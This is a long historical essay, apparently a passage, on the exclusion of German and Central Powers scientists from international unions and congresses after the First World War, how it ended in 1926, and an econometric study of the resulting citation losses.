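The Solvay conferences in Brussels were small meetings at which invited physicists discussed a single problem for several days. Ernest Solvay paid for them, and Hendrik Lorentz presided. Scientists from the Central Powers made up 9 of the 24 participants in 1911 and 9 of 31 in 1913. None attended in 1921 or 1924.

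These conferences did not belong to the IRC, and Lorentz wanted German physicists back. But they took place in Brussels, which the German army had occupied for four years, and the organisers made an exception only for Albert Einstein, who had opposed the war. Einstein declined the 1921 invitation because he was in the United States that April, raising money for the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. In 1924 he declined because the organisers had invited none of his German colleagues, and he did not want his presence to make the exclusion look more reasonable than it was.

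Germans returned to the Solvay conference in 1927. Iaria and colleagues count five of the thirty participants as coming from the Central Powers. They class Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger as neutrals, but both took up German professorships that year, and including them would bring the count to seven. The conference became famous for its debates on quantum mechanics, the new theory of atoms. Much of that theory came from Germany, so it is hard to imagine the same debates with the 1924 guest list.

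Physicists also had a union on paper. Too few countries were represented at Brussels in 1919 to found one, but those present were already drafting recommendations, including one for a journal of precise measurement that would show, among other things, that Allied instruments were better than those of the Central Powers. The mood had changed by the time the union held its founding assembly in Paris in December 1923. Britain's William Bragg was president and France's Henri Abraham was secretary general, and the vice-presidents included Lorentz and the Dane Martin Knudsen. The Dutch Physical Society refused to take part, although Lorentz went.

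According to Navarro, in *International scientific institutions between war and peace*, IUPAP's founders agreed informally to keep the union mostly dormant until German physicists could join. In July 1925 its assembly voted unanimously to hold no congress until the Germans could attend freely. Fauque and Fox, in *IUPAP and the Interwar World of Science* (2024), name Bragg, Abraham and Lorentz as the leading supporters of this policy. The union did not hold another assembly until 1931 and held its first real congress in 1934.

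The vote was a stronger protest than anything the mathematicians managed, and a Frenchman helped to lead it. But the union's officers probably found it easier to give up a congress on principle because they had none ready to hold. The union had already tried to organise one in 1923 and had ended up with a week of public lectures attached to an anniversary of the French Physical Society. According to Fauque and Fox, it later could not cope even with organising an assembly.

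Astronomers made the opposite choice. By the early 1920s their union already had 32 specialised commissions, according to Lalli and Navarro's *Globalizing Physics*, and German astronomers could not sit on any of them.

### Chemistry: meetings without German

The chemists' union worked in French and English, and German had no standing. This affected members as well as outsiders. After Switzerland joined, a chemist from Zurich had to address the union in French or English.

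Allied scientists in other fields had similar plans. In October 1918 leading French physicists, including Marie Curie and Paul Langevin, called for a new international journal in French, English and perhaps Italian. At the Strasbourg congress, manuscripts in any language other than French had to be typewritten, though this may have been mainly to help the printers.

A union could decide which languages its members used at meetings, but chemists still depended on German handbooks. The language rules therefore did more to insult German chemists than to make their language unnecessary. In response to the insult, the German academies made equal status for the German language one of their conditions for joining the IRC in January 1926.

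Chemists also lost German help with their reference works. Before the war, Charles Marie edited annual tables of physical and chemical constants in Paris, with the German chemist Max Bodenstein as a leading collaborator. The governments of Germany, Austria and Hungary helped pay for them. After the war the tables became an Allied project with neutral support, and Bodenstein did not return to the work until 1930.

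The physicists suspended their union's work, but the chemists continued theirs and elected a Dutch president, Ernst Cohen. In July 1925 he warned Picard that several countries, including the Netherlands, were thinking of leaving the IRC. Cohen believed their departure would be the beginning of the end for the council and its unions.

### Physiology: from Paris to Edinburgh

Physiologists had held an international congress every three years since 1889. When they resumed the congresses in Paris in 1920, they excluded colleagues from the defeated countries. The organisers of the next congress, due in Edinburgh in 1923, had to decide whether to do the same. Cervero tells the story in *Science and politics* using the organisers' letters, which he found in the physiology department's library.

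Edward Sharpey-Schafer, the university's professor of physiology, headed the committee. He had lost both his sons in the war, one at the Battle of Jutland. He and his colleagues believed that science was universal and that everyone who worked in it should be able to attend, so they invited physiologists from all countries, including Germany and Austria. In January 1923 the American Physiological Society wrote to support them, saying that "science knows no creed".

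French and Belgian physiologists threatened to stay away, as French mathematicians did over the 1924 congress, but Sharpey-Schafer went ahead anyway. Some of them did stay away, and one Frenchman, E. Maignon, wrote that the reason was the presence of Germans. More than 400 physiologists still came and heard John Macleod of Toronto lecture on insulin, a few months before he shared the Nobel Prize for its discovery. The association that offered rooms in women students' hostels had agreed unanimously to take German and Austrian guests, but promised to try to keep the Germans apart from the French.

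The Edinburgh congress shows that the threat was weaker than the Toronto mathematicians believed a year later. Some French and Belgian guests stayed away, but the congress went ahead. Sharpey-Schafer was also hard to attack, because he had lost two sons in the war and nobody could accuse him of not understanding the suffering it had caused.

### Why some fields kept to the rule

Physiologists had no union until 1953, so no council could stop the Edinburgh committee from inviting Germans in 1923. In fields without a union, the hosts decided whether to invite them. Physiologists in Paris had excluded Germans in 1920, and so had the organisers of the Solvay conferences in Belgium, although no rule required either group to do so.

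In fields with a union, where a congress met made much less difference. Toronto was far from the battlefields, and Fields had no wish to punish anyone, but he ran the congress by the IRC's rules. The astronomers' union still had no German members when it met in Cambridge, England, in 1925. A union could not admit Germany on its own, because the IRC's assembly had decided in July 1922 that only countries belonging to the council could join one. After that, the most a union could do for the Germans was stop working, as the physicists' union did.

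How much a field needed German scientists seems to have mattered less. Mathematicians relied on German work about as much as physicists did, and many of the American mathematicians had trained in Germany, yet the mathematicians held two congresses without Germans while the physicists held none. Astronomers needed observers in as many countries as possible and had long worked with German observatories, but they built the most active union of all without them. Their union already had projects that its members did not want to interrupt, whereas the physicists had little to lose by waiting.

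The Circolo Matematico di Palermo, a mathematical society in Sicily with members in many countries, kept its German members after the war. Because the society controlled its own membership, its director, Michele De Franchis, could refuse to follow Picard and Vito Volterra in excluding Germans. David Hilbert and Edmund Landau of Göttingen therefore remained members alongside Picard. But their membership did not get them into the 1920 International Congress of Mathematicians in Strasbourg, and the society was short of money for its journal.

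### Ways round the boycott

The Institute for Theoretical Physics in Copenhagen, which Niels Bohr opened in 1921, was the most productive meeting place for physicists. *The Copenhagen community* (Kojevnikov, 2013) describes it as one of the few places that encouraged scientists from hostile nations to work together. Denmark had been neutral and hoped to gain influence in science by mediating between larger countries. After the war it set up a state fund for its scientists' international work, and Bohr used it to invite his first foreign visitors, who mostly came from small countries in northern and central Europe. The Rockefeller Foundation in New York added a grant and later paid for fellowships.

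The fellowships suited young Germans especially well. A researcher without a professorship at a German university usually taught as a *Privatdozent*, a lecturer who lived largely on his students' fees, which inflation had made almost worthless. A year abroad on foreign money offered him a living as well as a scientific opportunity. Heisenberg came from Germany, Wolfgang Pauli from Austria by way of Germany, Paul Dirac from England and John Slater from the United States.

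Kojevnikov credits this mixture of visitors with solving problems that had stalled Bohr's own theory of the atom, and with developing much of the new quantum mechanics by 1927. Göttingen also deserves a good share of the credit, since Heisenberg worked out his first version of the theory there in 1925. But he and his colleagues there also benefited from having a place to argue with foreigners.

Bohr's institute could take only a small number of people, most of them young theorists who needed little equipment. It had nothing comparable to offer an older chemist with a laboratory to run, or a German botanist who wanted to discuss the naming of plants. Bohr also could not get Germany a vote on international standards. He and his brother Harald, a mathematician, were impatient with the boycott. In September 1925 they told a visiting Rockefeller official that the Scandinavian countries would probably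 leave the IRC if the boycott continued, because German science mattered to them as much as any other nation's.

Specialists in mechanics had no union or congress of their own, so they got around the exclusion by starting a congress. Theodore von Kármán, a Hungarian who taught at Aachen in Germany, and the Italian mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita invited colleagues who studied the flow of air and water to Innsbruck, Austria, in September 1922. The IRC excluded Austria, but Levi-Civita's Italy had helped found the council. A few dozen people came, mainly from the former Central Powers, Italy, the Netherlands and Scandinavia. French and British colleagues largely stayed away.

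In April 1924 the Dutch engineers Cornelis Biezeno and Jan Burgers held a much larger congress at Delft, on mechanics in general. About 200 people came, including Ludwig Prandtl of Göttingen, the leading German researcher on the flow of air, and Geoffrey Taylor, his closest British counterpart. Four months later the mathematicians met in Toronto with no Germans present.

Scientists took part at Innsbruck and Delft as individuals, not as national delegates, so the organisers never had to decide which countries belonged. This worked well for a young field whose members mostly needed to hear one another's results. It would not have worked for astronomers, who needed long-term agreements between observatories, or for mathematicians, whose established congress already had French defenders. The Delft organisers planned further congresses, but they could not give German scientists a voice in the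 unions.

Almost anyone who already had friends abroad could visit them or write to them privately. Hardy could go to Jena in 1921 because no IRC rule barred an Englishman from attending a German meeting. In July 1924, a month before the Toronto congress, he asked Einstein for a short greeting to read at the London Mathematical Society's anniversary dinner, according to the Einstein Papers Project. Mittag-Leffler also asked leading mathematicians on both sides to write for his Swedish journal, *Acta Mathematica*. When the French mathematician Camille Jordan died in 1922, Mittag-Leffler tried and failed to persuade Landau to write the obituary.

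Such contacts favoured people who had made their names before 1914. Hardy could write to Einstein because each knew who the other was. A student who had started university in 1919 had no foreign friends to write to, and would normally have made them at a congress. Most visits were also by foreigners to Germany, because until the end of 1923 inflation made Germany cheap for them and foreign travel nearly impossible for most Germans without outside help.

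Foreigners also sent money. In 1920 Fritz Haber and Friedrich Schmidt-Ott, a former Prussian minister of culture, set up an emergency association, the Notgemeinschaft der Deutschen Wissenschaft, to pay for research that German universities could no longer afford. Most of its funds came from the German government, but Hajime Hoshi, a Japanese drug manufacturer, gave it money for chemistry, and the American company General Electric helped to fund atomic physics. The Rockefeller Foundation helped medical researchers, and in New York the German-born anthropologist Franz Boas organised an appeal to supply German and Austrian libraries with foreign journals.

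The donors, some of them American, lived in countries that had fought Germany and whose academies belonged to the IRC, so they were paying for German research while the council kept German scientists out. Because of the inflation, even modest gifts in dollars bought a lot. The money went to researchers in Germany who could convince the association's committees that their work was worth supporting, and it paid for journals, instruments and young scientists' living costs. But German physicists with American grants still had no say in the union that was supposed to settle the units they used.

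## How the exclusion ended, 1921–1931

Only the IRC's general assembly could repeal the exclusion rule, and it normally met every three years. Opponents therefore had to wait until July 1922 for their first attempt and until July 1925 for their second. They succeeded at an extraordinary assembly in June 1926.

| Assembly in Brussels | Who proposed the change | What they proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
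| July 1922 | Sweden | A more lenient policy towards the Germans | Failed, as did a weaker version |
| July 1925 | The Netherlands and Denmark | Lifting the ban on German membership | Won a majority of those present, but needed two-thirds of all members |
| 29 June 1926 | Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands | Deleting the exclusion rule | Passed |

### The attempts of 1922 and 1925

*Hendrik Lorentz, Robert Millikan, and interwar reconciliation* (van Delft, 2022) describes fierce clashes over the Swedish proposal. Belgian and French delegates shouted "Never!" even at the weaker version. Yet the International Research Council was inviting other countries to join. According to notes printed with its statutes, it invited Egypt, Peru and Morocco in 1922, and Finland, Latvia and Tunis in 1925. Morocco and Tunis were French protectorates, so they were unlikely to vote against France. Any country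 that joined and then stayed away also made the two-thirds majority needed for repeal slightly harder to reach.

Much of the opposition inside the council came from the Netherlands. The Groningen astronomer Jacobus Kapteyn had protested against the exclusion from the start, but he died five weeks before the 1922 assembly. Somsen lists the best-known Dutch mediators after Kapteyn as the physicist Hendrik Lorentz, the chemist Ernst Cohen, the biologist F. A. F. C. Went and the astronomer Willem de Sitter. They could have pressed their academy to leave the IRC in protest. By staying they kept a vote and could still threaten to leave, but they had to work within a rule they opposed. Fox describes this as the dilemma of Cohen, who served the chemists' union loyally, as its president from 1925 to 1928, while trying to get the ban relaxed.

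Lorentz was patient with the Belgians. In August 1923 Einstein told him that he would rather not come to the next Solvay conference in Brussels, and said that the Munich physicist Arnold Sommerfeld thought it excluded Germans. Lorentz (1923) replied in September that the statutes contained no such rule. He wrote that the door was still ajar, but that he could not open it wider for some years, because the institute was in Belgium and was founded by a man who had suffered severely in the war, evidently Ernest Solvay. German physicists returned to the conference in 1927, so his estimate was about right.

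He also had friends among the Americans. Early in 1922 he had lectured in Pasadena, where George Ellery Hale and Robert Millikan were building up the California Institute of Technology. Hale had designed much of the IRC, and by May 1924 he feared that the exclusion would destroy it. He wrote to Arthur Schuster that the council could not let the French "iron hand" wreck it, and that Millikan felt even more strongly. Millikan took Hale's place at an executive committee meeting that year and came away with no doubt that the council would invite Germany in July 1925.

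By 1923, according to Fox, many American chemists also agreed with William Albert Noyes, a powerful figure in the American Chemical Society, that it was time to admit German chemists to the council and the chemists' union.

This was only partly a reversal. Van Delft writes that British and American delegates to the London conference of October 1918 already wanted to admit the Central Powers eventually, provided that they openly rejected the policies that had led to the war. The French and Belgians wanted to keep them out. Scientists in the British dominions were also losing patience with the ban. *The Ban Should Be Lifted*, a newspaper report from Sydney, describes a conference of the Australian National Research Council in August 1922 that unanimously favoured ending it and resolved to press for this in London. The Australians met three weeks after the Swedish proposal had failed, so their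 support could not count in a vote until 1925.

That July the Dutch and Danish delegates moved to lift the ban, and Lorentz defended the motion vigorously. He had asked Millikan beforehand only for "benevolent neutrality", perhaps because he feared that open American pressure would make the French more stubborn. Most of the representatives present voted in favour, but the motion failed. According to Van Delft, it needed the support of two-thirds of the member countries, though the requirement was more probably two-thirds of their votes. So many members were absent that the motion would have failed even if every country present had supported it.

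The result angered the majority. Millikan had already warned Lorentz that the council would fall apart if it did nothing about Germany that summer. Cohen and the Bohr brothers now spoke of whole countries leaving. The threat was serious because a council without the Netherlands and Scandinavia would have been little more than a group of wartime allies.

### Locarno and the repeal

Three months after the vote, relations between France and Germany improved sharply. In October 1925, at Locarno in Switzerland, Germany accepted its borders with France and Belgium, and Britain and Italy agreed to guarantee them. The agreements were to take effect once Germany joined the League of Nations, which the victors had founded to keep the peace.

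The IRC met in Brussels on 29 June 1926 instead of waiting for its next regular assembly in 1928. At this one-day meeting, it deleted the exclusion rule and invited Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria to join.

Historians weigh the causes differently. Fox thinks that after Locarno the council had no choice but to review its statutes. Schroeder-Gudehus, in *Vorausgeschickt*, gives much of the credit to the neutral academies and ranks the political pressure that followed Locarno second.

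The dates support both views. The majority of July 1925 existed before Locarno, so the treaties cannot have created it. Scientists from neutral countries, with British and American support, had already won over most of the active members. But they had been trying since 1922 to persuade the French and Belgians, without success. Eleven months after the neutrals' defeat, the repeal passed under the same statutes. Siegmund-Schultze writes that the political pressure on Émile Picard and others had by then reached a critical point. Most likely, the neutrals supplied the majority and the threat to leave, and Locarno weakened the minority blocking them.

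Germany's entry into the League of Nations had less to do with the end of the exclusion. *The boycott against German scientists and the German language* (2013) links the end of the boycott to that entry, and Fox reports that the new rules made any member of the League eligible for the council. But Germany joined the League only in September 1926, more than two months after the repeal, so the assembly could have acted only on the expectation that Germany would join. League membership does help explain which countries the council invited. Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria were already members, but Turkey, the main successor to the Ottoman Empire, was not and received no invitation.

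### The counter-boycott

The German academies declined. They had been developing a common position since the summer of 1919, when Hermann Diels proposed that the Prussian Academy set up a central office to review all approaches to and from foreign scholars. That August the academy warned its counterpart in Vienna that individual Germans might otherwise take irreversible steps. Grau finds that offers of contact from Britain and the United States had arrived by early September, so some scholars were ready to make peace on their own.

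On 4 October 1919 the academies of Berlin, Göttingen, Heidelberg, Leipzig, Munich and Vienna agreed unanimously to resume international relations if foreign scholars wanted them on the basis of full reciprocity. They advised German universities, libraries, museums and individual researchers to keep their distance from the former enemy countries until then. Germans were to refuse requests from scholars in those countries for information, publications or research material until the other side had proved that it would treat Germans as equals.

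Reciprocity was a reasonable demand, but in practice these terms resembled the boycott that had prompted them. A British chemist who had always opposed the exclusion came under suspicion because of his nationality and had to prove his good faith. Grau calls the policy a kind of counter-boycott and thinks it was as certain to fail as the boycott.

The German-speaking academies also tried to save the IAA. In October 1919 they declared, with Vienna abstaining, that the Allies had destroyed it. They then asked other academies for their opinion. Stockholm and Helsinki thought the association still existed, while Amsterdam and Copenhagen thought that in practice it did not. In April 1921 the German-speaking academies voted unanimously to agree with Stockholm and Helsinki. This was useful to them because, if the association still existed, they already belonged to an international body and did not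 need anyone's permission to return.

The last attempt to revive the old association had Russian help. Vladimir Steklov, vice-president of the Russian academy, came to Berlin late in 1925 and strongly supported the idea. His academy approved it in principle in January 1926, but worried that a joint appeal from Russia and the former Central Powers would look political, so it wanted the academies in Rome, Washington and perhaps Amsterdam to sign as well. The theologian Adolf von Harnack told the Prussian Academy that the plan would not work, and that it would be better to replace both the old association and the new bodies with something else. Steklov died in May 1926, and the idea went no further.

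Dutch negotiators visited Berlin in March 1926 to find out what would persuade the Germans to join. They were disappointed to learn that the German academies wanted equal status for their language and expected the council to criticise its own origins and past conduct. On 14 June, two weeks before the repeal, the Dutch academy replied that it had always opposed demands for retractions as impossible, whichever side made them. It promised to do everything it could in Brussels, after which Germany and Austria would have to decide for themselves.

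At a meeting in Munich on 28 November, the academies decided not to join the IRC immediately, though they did not rule out further negotiations. By then Germany was in the League, and the academies could no longer complain that the statutes kept them out. Their representatives objected that the IRC was political and that it covered only the natural sciences, whereas each German academy also included the humanities. They added that the French had cancelled preliminary talks. In December the Vienna academy drafted a reply that also objected to giving states votes according to their population.

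That last objection is hard to take at face value, because Germany had more than 60 million people and so would have had as many votes as France. The point about the humanities had more substance, because an academy could not easily send only half of its members into an international body. The discussion in Munich also suggests a more practical reason, since several of those present pointed out that Germans were already taking part in congresses as equals while the council was losing prestige. They had little to gain by joining and thought they would lose some dignity. They had also agreed with the German universities that none of them would enter a politicised organisation.

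Somsen finds that the Dutch mediators' negotiations were all about the recognition of national greatness, and the German conditions fit that description. The council had given the academies the right to join, but not the admission of fault they wanted.

The German government was trying to bring the country back into international organisations, but in 1926 the German academies refused to take part, which van Delft writes was against the government's express wishes. Their refusal showed that German professors could defy their government. During the war, the Americans Russell Chittenden and W. W. Campbell had argued that working with these professors meant working with the government, because it appointed them.

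The academies also disagreed among themselves on some points. Vienna was under pressure from the Austrian government to answer, but would not act without the others. Göttingen wanted a colder reply to the council and a warmer one to the separate union for the humanities. Heidelberg doubted the wisdom of even offering more talks, because it believed international research no longer depended on the council.

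Lorentz tried again after Millikan suggested a new attempt in September 1927. He planned a small meeting of German academy presidents, members of the IRC's executive committee and a representative of the Royal Society. He and Einstein would represent the League's committee on intellectual cooperation, which Lorentz now chaired. He was prepared to discuss changes to the council itself. The Germans refused to go to Geneva, so the organisers proposed Haarlem, where Lorentz lived. Then the German under-secretary at the League, Albert Dufour-Féronce, withdrew, and the meeting lost its official standing. Lorentz fell ill in January 1928 while writing to Millikan about the plan, and died on 4 February without finishing the letter.

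### Bologna, 1928

The next mathematics congress tested whether German scientists would follow their academies and stay outside. It was originally planned for Belgium, but Siegmund-Schultze reports that this plan fell through almost as soon as the mathematicians in Toronto had asked the IRC to reconsider its ban, and Italy offered to host instead. Salvatore Pincherle, the main organiser at Bologna and president of the mathematical union, went to great lengths to open the congress to everyone. He invited the German mathematicians, although their position was irregular because Germany had still not joined the union.

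Ludwig Bieberbach in Berlin and L. E. J. Brouwer in Amsterdam called on German mathematicians to stay away from the congress. Brouwer, who was Dutch, strongly disliked French nationalism and sided with Germany. Bieberbach and his Berlin colleague Erhard Schmidt objected to parts of the programme, including an excursion to Riva del Garda, a town that Italy had gained from Austria after the war. That destination was arguably tactless, but Pincherle had done what opponents of the boycott had wanted for eight years. Siegmund-Schultze notes the paradox that Bieberbach and Schmidt, who had objected to the boycott, now boycotted the congress that ended it.

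David Hilbert of Göttingen, the most eminent German mathematician of the time, thought that staying away from the Bologna congress would harm German science and be discourteous to the Italians. Although ill, he led the German delegation there in September 1928, and the congress gave it a standing ovation. Hilbert told the participants that mathematics recognised no differences between peoples or races.

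Hilbert clearly had more support. More people came from Germany than from France or the United States, and more Germans came than had gone to the last congress before the war, so the call to stay away cannot have kept many at home. The mathematical union gained nothing from the reconciliation. Germany never joined it, and Schappacher notes that it disbanded in 1932. The congresses continued without it.

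### Fritz Haber at Liège and the end of the council

Two years later, in September 1930, Germany sent a large delegation to the assembly of the chemists' union at Liège, Belgium, and it too received a standing ovation. The chemists then went further and elected Fritz Haber as a vice-president for four years. Fox thinks the members expected Haber to become president eventually, but Haber died in January 1934.

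The assembly that chose Haber met in Liège, the first Belgian city that the German army attacked in 1914. Haber had signed the Manifesto of the 93 and organised the chlorine attack near Ypres, and the Allies had more reason to resent him than any other German chemist. Only a few years earlier, Belgian delegates had refused to sit in a council with any German. Chemists from many countries took part in the vote, so it did not necessarily reflect what most Belgians felt, but it suggests that in chemistry the objection to working with Germans had lost most of its force.

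By then the IRC had little authority left. German scientists were taking part in congresses and even holding office, although their country belonged to neither the council nor, in most cases, the unions. In July 1930 the council began the procedure for replacing itself. On 11 July 1931 it met in Brussels together with its successor, the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU). According to the official proceedings listed in Schroeder-Gudehus's *Les scientifiques et la paix*, this was the old council's last assembly and ICSU's first. Picard had been president of the old council throughout its existence.

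The new council, ICSU, was a federation of self-governing unions. Chemists or astronomers could now decide which countries to work with without a central body's approval, so no group of academies could again shut a country out of every science with one clause. The German academies refused to join ICSU too. Those in West Germany joined in 1952 and those in East Germany in 1961.

### Why the exclusion outlasted the war

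The exclusion rule stayed in force until June 1926, more than seven and a half years after the fighting stopped in November 1918. The IRC's voting rules certainly explain the last of those years. If a simple majority of those present had been enough, the council would have lifted the ban on Germany in July 1925. The voting rules explain the earlier years less well, because nothing suggests that the Swedes had majority support in 1922.

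In 1919 the Allied academies also founded a union for the humanities, the Union Académique Internationale, in Brussels. Its first president was Henri Pirenne, a Belgian historian who had been a prisoner in Germany during the war. Schappacher notes that its statutes did not explicitly bar the Central Powers, although its founders plainly meant to keep them out. By 1922 the union was asking the Vienna academy to join, four years before the IRC could do the same. But it invited the German academies only in November 1926, after the IRC had done so. The IRC's written rules therefore probably kept Austrian scientists out for longer than their colleagues' hostility alone would have, while hostility itself seems to have been the obstacle for the Germans.

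The delegates who shouted in 1922 came from Belgium and France, the two western countries the German army had occupied, where grief and memories of the war were strongest. Lorentz badly wanted the Germans back, but he accepted that the Belgians needed more time. *The Philosopher and the Rooster* (Somsen, 2020) helps to explain why appeals to the unity of science did so little to persuade these delegates. Henri Bergson and other Allied scholars had presented the war as a defence of universal civilisation against Germany, and they carried this language into the institutions of the peace. A scholar who believed it could keep Germans out and still think of himself as an internationalist. But grief cannot explain the timing of the repeal, since memories of the war had hardly changed in Belgium and France between July 1925 and June 1926.

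French security policy fits the timing much better. French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, in 1923 to enforce reparations payments, and they were still there when the 1925 motion failed. They left that August, the Locarno agreements followed in October, and the exclusion ended eight months later. The Allied academies also feared German power in science, and wanted to prevent German researchers from regaining their prewar dominance. But scholars were not simply carrying out their governments' wishes. In 1919 the Allied governments had been ready to share the Metre Convention with Germany, when their academies would share nothing. The better explanation is that the defenders of the exclusion could hold out against their foreign colleagues while French policy was also hostile to Germany, but not for long afterwards.

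No German academy could have joined before June 1926, so German refusal cannot have kept the rule in place, but it did make the mediators' work harder. In 1918 the British and American delegates had wanted the Central Powers to reject the policies that had led to the war. The German academies never did so, and by 1926 they were asking the council for a retraction instead. By early 1921, many signatories of the manifesto had told Hans Wehberg that they regretted it. If the Prussian Academy had publicly expressed similar regret, Lorentz and Hale could have cited it to the Belgians.

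After the repeal, the German academies stayed out of the council mainly by choice. The exclusion rule had kept them out for just under seven years. They then remained outside the council and its successor for another 26, although the Nazi dictatorship and a second war account for much of that time.

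## What the rupture cost science

Opponents of the boycott often said that it harmed science, but they could not measure the damage. Almost a century later, Iaria and colleagues tried to measure it by comparing what thousands of scientists cited and published before and after 1914. They found large losses among researchers who had depended on work from the other side in the war. The evidence for those losses is fairly strong, but it cannot separate the damage caused by the boycott from the damage caused by the war itself.

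### The data

Most journals of the time did not print where an author worked. Even Max Planck's 1901 paper that began quantum theory gave no affiliation. To identify each author's country, Iaria and colleagues digitised two editions of *Minerva*, a handbook that listed university professors worldwide. The 1914 edition had 36,777 names from 973 universities. Of those listed, 15,891 worked in medicine, biology, chemistry, physics or mathematics, the five fields in the study.

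The economists matched the names with papers from 160 leading journals published between 1900 and 1930, and the works those papers cited. They also collected the names of all 993 people nominated for a science Nobel Prize between 1905 and 1945, and the full text of 2.5 million US patents from 1920 to 1979. They put each country on the side the IRC later assigned it to, so American scientists count as Allied from the start of the war, although the United States stayed out until 1917.

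The papers came from the Web of Science, a database whose older journals were selected largely by how often scientists cited them after the Second World War. It covers American, British and German journals well but French ones less well, so French scientists are underrepresented in the sample. This matters little for measuring changes over time.

### Late journals

Librarians at Harvard stamped each journal issue with the date it arrived. Iaria and colleagues used these stamps to calculate how long foreign journals took to reach the library. The table gives the average delay in days for three of these journals.

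| Journal | Before the war | 1917 | 1919 | 1921–1923 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* (Germany) | 26 | about 500 | about 150 | about 100 |
| *Comptes Rendus* (France) | 21 | 45 | 57 | back to the prewar level |
| *Nature* (Britain) | 10 | 27 | – | 19 |

The delay for the *Annalen der Physik*, the German journal that published Einstein's 1905 papers, followed a similar pattern. Issues also reached the University of Heidelberg, in Germany, later than usual during the war, but the delay increased far less there than at Harvard. Most of the delay at Harvard therefore arose after the issues left the printer, and the British blockade is the obvious cause.

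In 1917 an American chemist could easily have unknowingly repeated an experiment that a German had published more than a year earlier. The 100-day delay of the early 1920s was a much smaller handicap. The boycott probably didn't cause this delay, because the IRC had no rule against subscribing to German journals. By 1927 the chemistry journal was arriving almost as quickly as before the war. These delays are for Harvard, which had one of the richest university libraries in the world, so scientists elsewhere may have waited longer.

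### Fewer citations across the lines

Iaria and colleagues then examined 35,126 papers' references to research from the previous five years. They sorted these references by whether the research came from the author's own country, another country on the same side, or the other side. After 1914, the share of references to research from the other side fell by 0.22 relative to the share to research from home, which they describe as a decline of about 85%.

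The 0.22 is a change in the gap between two shares, which widens both when scientists cite the enemy less and when they cite their own country more. The 85% therefore does not mean that 85% of the citations disappeared. On the same measure, citations to the most important 1% of enemy research fell by 131%, which would be impossible for an ordinary share. But the three shares add up to almost exactly 100%, so the ordinary shares can still be approximated from the published estimates.

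| Period | Own country | Other countries on the same side | The other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 61% | 14% | 26% |
| Average, 1915–1930 | 70% | 16% | 14% |
| Worst point, around 1919 | 78% | 14% | 7% |

Citations to the other side roughly halved over the whole period and were down by almost three-quarters at the worst point. Scientists mostly replaced them with citations to work from their own country.

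Authors on both sides shifted their citations towards research from their own side. A decline in the quality of German research could not explain this pattern, because German authors would then have cited German work less too.

Research topics on the two sides also became less similar. The economists compared titles using latent semantic analysis, which rates two titles as similar if their words tend to occur in the same contexts, even if they share no words. For each paper they found the most similar recent title from its own country, from allied countries and from the other side. After 1914, similarity to titles from the other side fell by about 0.5 standard deviations relative to titles from the same country, while similarity to titles from allied countries did not clearly change. Every title in the database had been translated into English, so differences in language are unlikely to explain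 the fall. The result hardly changed when the economists left out chemistry, the field most involved in weapons research.

### Ignorance or refusal to cite

A French chemist who did not cite a German paper in 1920 might never have seen it, or might have left it out on purpose. To separate these possibilities, Iaria and colleagues looked at citations to papers from before the war, which scientists on both sides had been able to read. A chemist who refused to cite Germans should have stopped citing their older papers too. Iaria and colleagues found no such drop after 1914 for papers from any year between 1903 and 1913. They concluded that scientists mostly did not know about the newer work.

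This is good evidence against a general refusal to cite the enemy, but a narrower refusal could have gone undetected. A chemist may have had to cite a standard German method from 1905 and still have left out a German rival's result from 1919. Some scientists may also have been unaware of new German work because they chose not to read the German journals in their library.

The hostility showed in nominations for the Nobel Prize. The Swedish academy asked scientists in many countries to propose candidates, and before the war they often proposed foreigners. The historian Elisabeth Crawford used what she called a chauvinism index to measure how strongly nominators favoured their compatriots. *The international aspirations of the Nobel Prize* (Physics Today, 2017) summarises her results for physics. In 1915 and 1916 every German nomination went to a German. From 1916 to 1920, scientists from the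 Allied countries nominated only two scientists from the Central Powers. George Ellery Hale proposed Johannes Stark in 1916, when the United States was still neutral, and the Frenchman Pierre Weiss proposed Albert Einstein in 1917.

Crawford found that the pattern continued after the war, when Einstein was the only German physicist whom French, British and American Nobel nominators seemed willing to accept. She later examined physics and chemistry in *Internationalism in Science as a Casualty of the First World War* (1988). Physics World's *Nobel population 1901–50* estimates that between a quarter and a third of the roughly 1,000 physicists active in Europe and North America in the early twentieth century were candidates or nominators for the physics prize.

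Before the war, Planck had support for a Nobel Prize on both sides of the Atlantic, but he then lost all of it outside the Central Powers and the neutral countries. His Allied colleagues knew his work well, so ignorance cannot explain the loss. The Swedish academy still gave him the 1918 prize, and it gave Stark the 1919 prize. Together with the citations, the nominations suggest that many scientists would no longer honour an enemy colleague but kept using his older work.

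### Biochemists and biologists

Fewer citations and different titles are not losses in themselves, since two separate groups of scientists might discover more between them than a single group would. Iaria and colleagues therefore asked whether scientists who had relied on research from the other side went on to publish less than those who had relied on research from home. Their main equation, with shortened labels, is:

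$$Y_{ift} = \beta_1(\text{Out}_{if} \times \text{Post}_t) + \beta_2(\text{In}_{if} \times \text{Post}_t) + \text{Scientist}_i + \text{Year}_t + X_{ift}\theta + \varepsilon_{ift}$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $Y_{ift}$ | Papers by scientist *i*, in a given field and country *f*, in year *t*, divided among co-authors and put on a common scale for all fields |
| $\text{Out}_{if}$ | Share of prewar citations in that field and country that went to top research from the other side |
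| $\text{In}_{if}$ | The same share for top research from foreign countries on the scientist's own side |
| $\text{Post}_t$ | 1 for years after 1914, otherwise 0 |
| $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ | How output changed after 1914 for those who relied on each kind of foreign research, compared with those who relied on top research from home |
| $\text{Scientist}_i$ | A constant for each scientist, which removes lasting differences in talent or working habits |
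| $\text{Year}_t$ | A constant for each year, which removes changes that affected everyone equally |
| $X_{ift}\theta$ | Controls for reliance on less important research, and for the usual rise and fall of output over a career in each field |
| $\varepsilon_{ift}$ | Everything the other terms leave unexplained |

The study measured each group's reliance from papers published before 1914, so the war could not have changed it. It included only the 8,734 scientists who held a university post by 1914 and met its other conditions, so changes in who entered the profession did not affect the result.

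American biochemists and biologists lived in the same country and went through the same war, but the biochemists lost access to much more of the research they needed. Germany led the world in biochemistry before the war. When American biochemists cited top research, 32% of those citations went to work from countries on the other side of the war, mainly Germany, and 56% went to American work. For American biologists, the figures were 6% and 67%.

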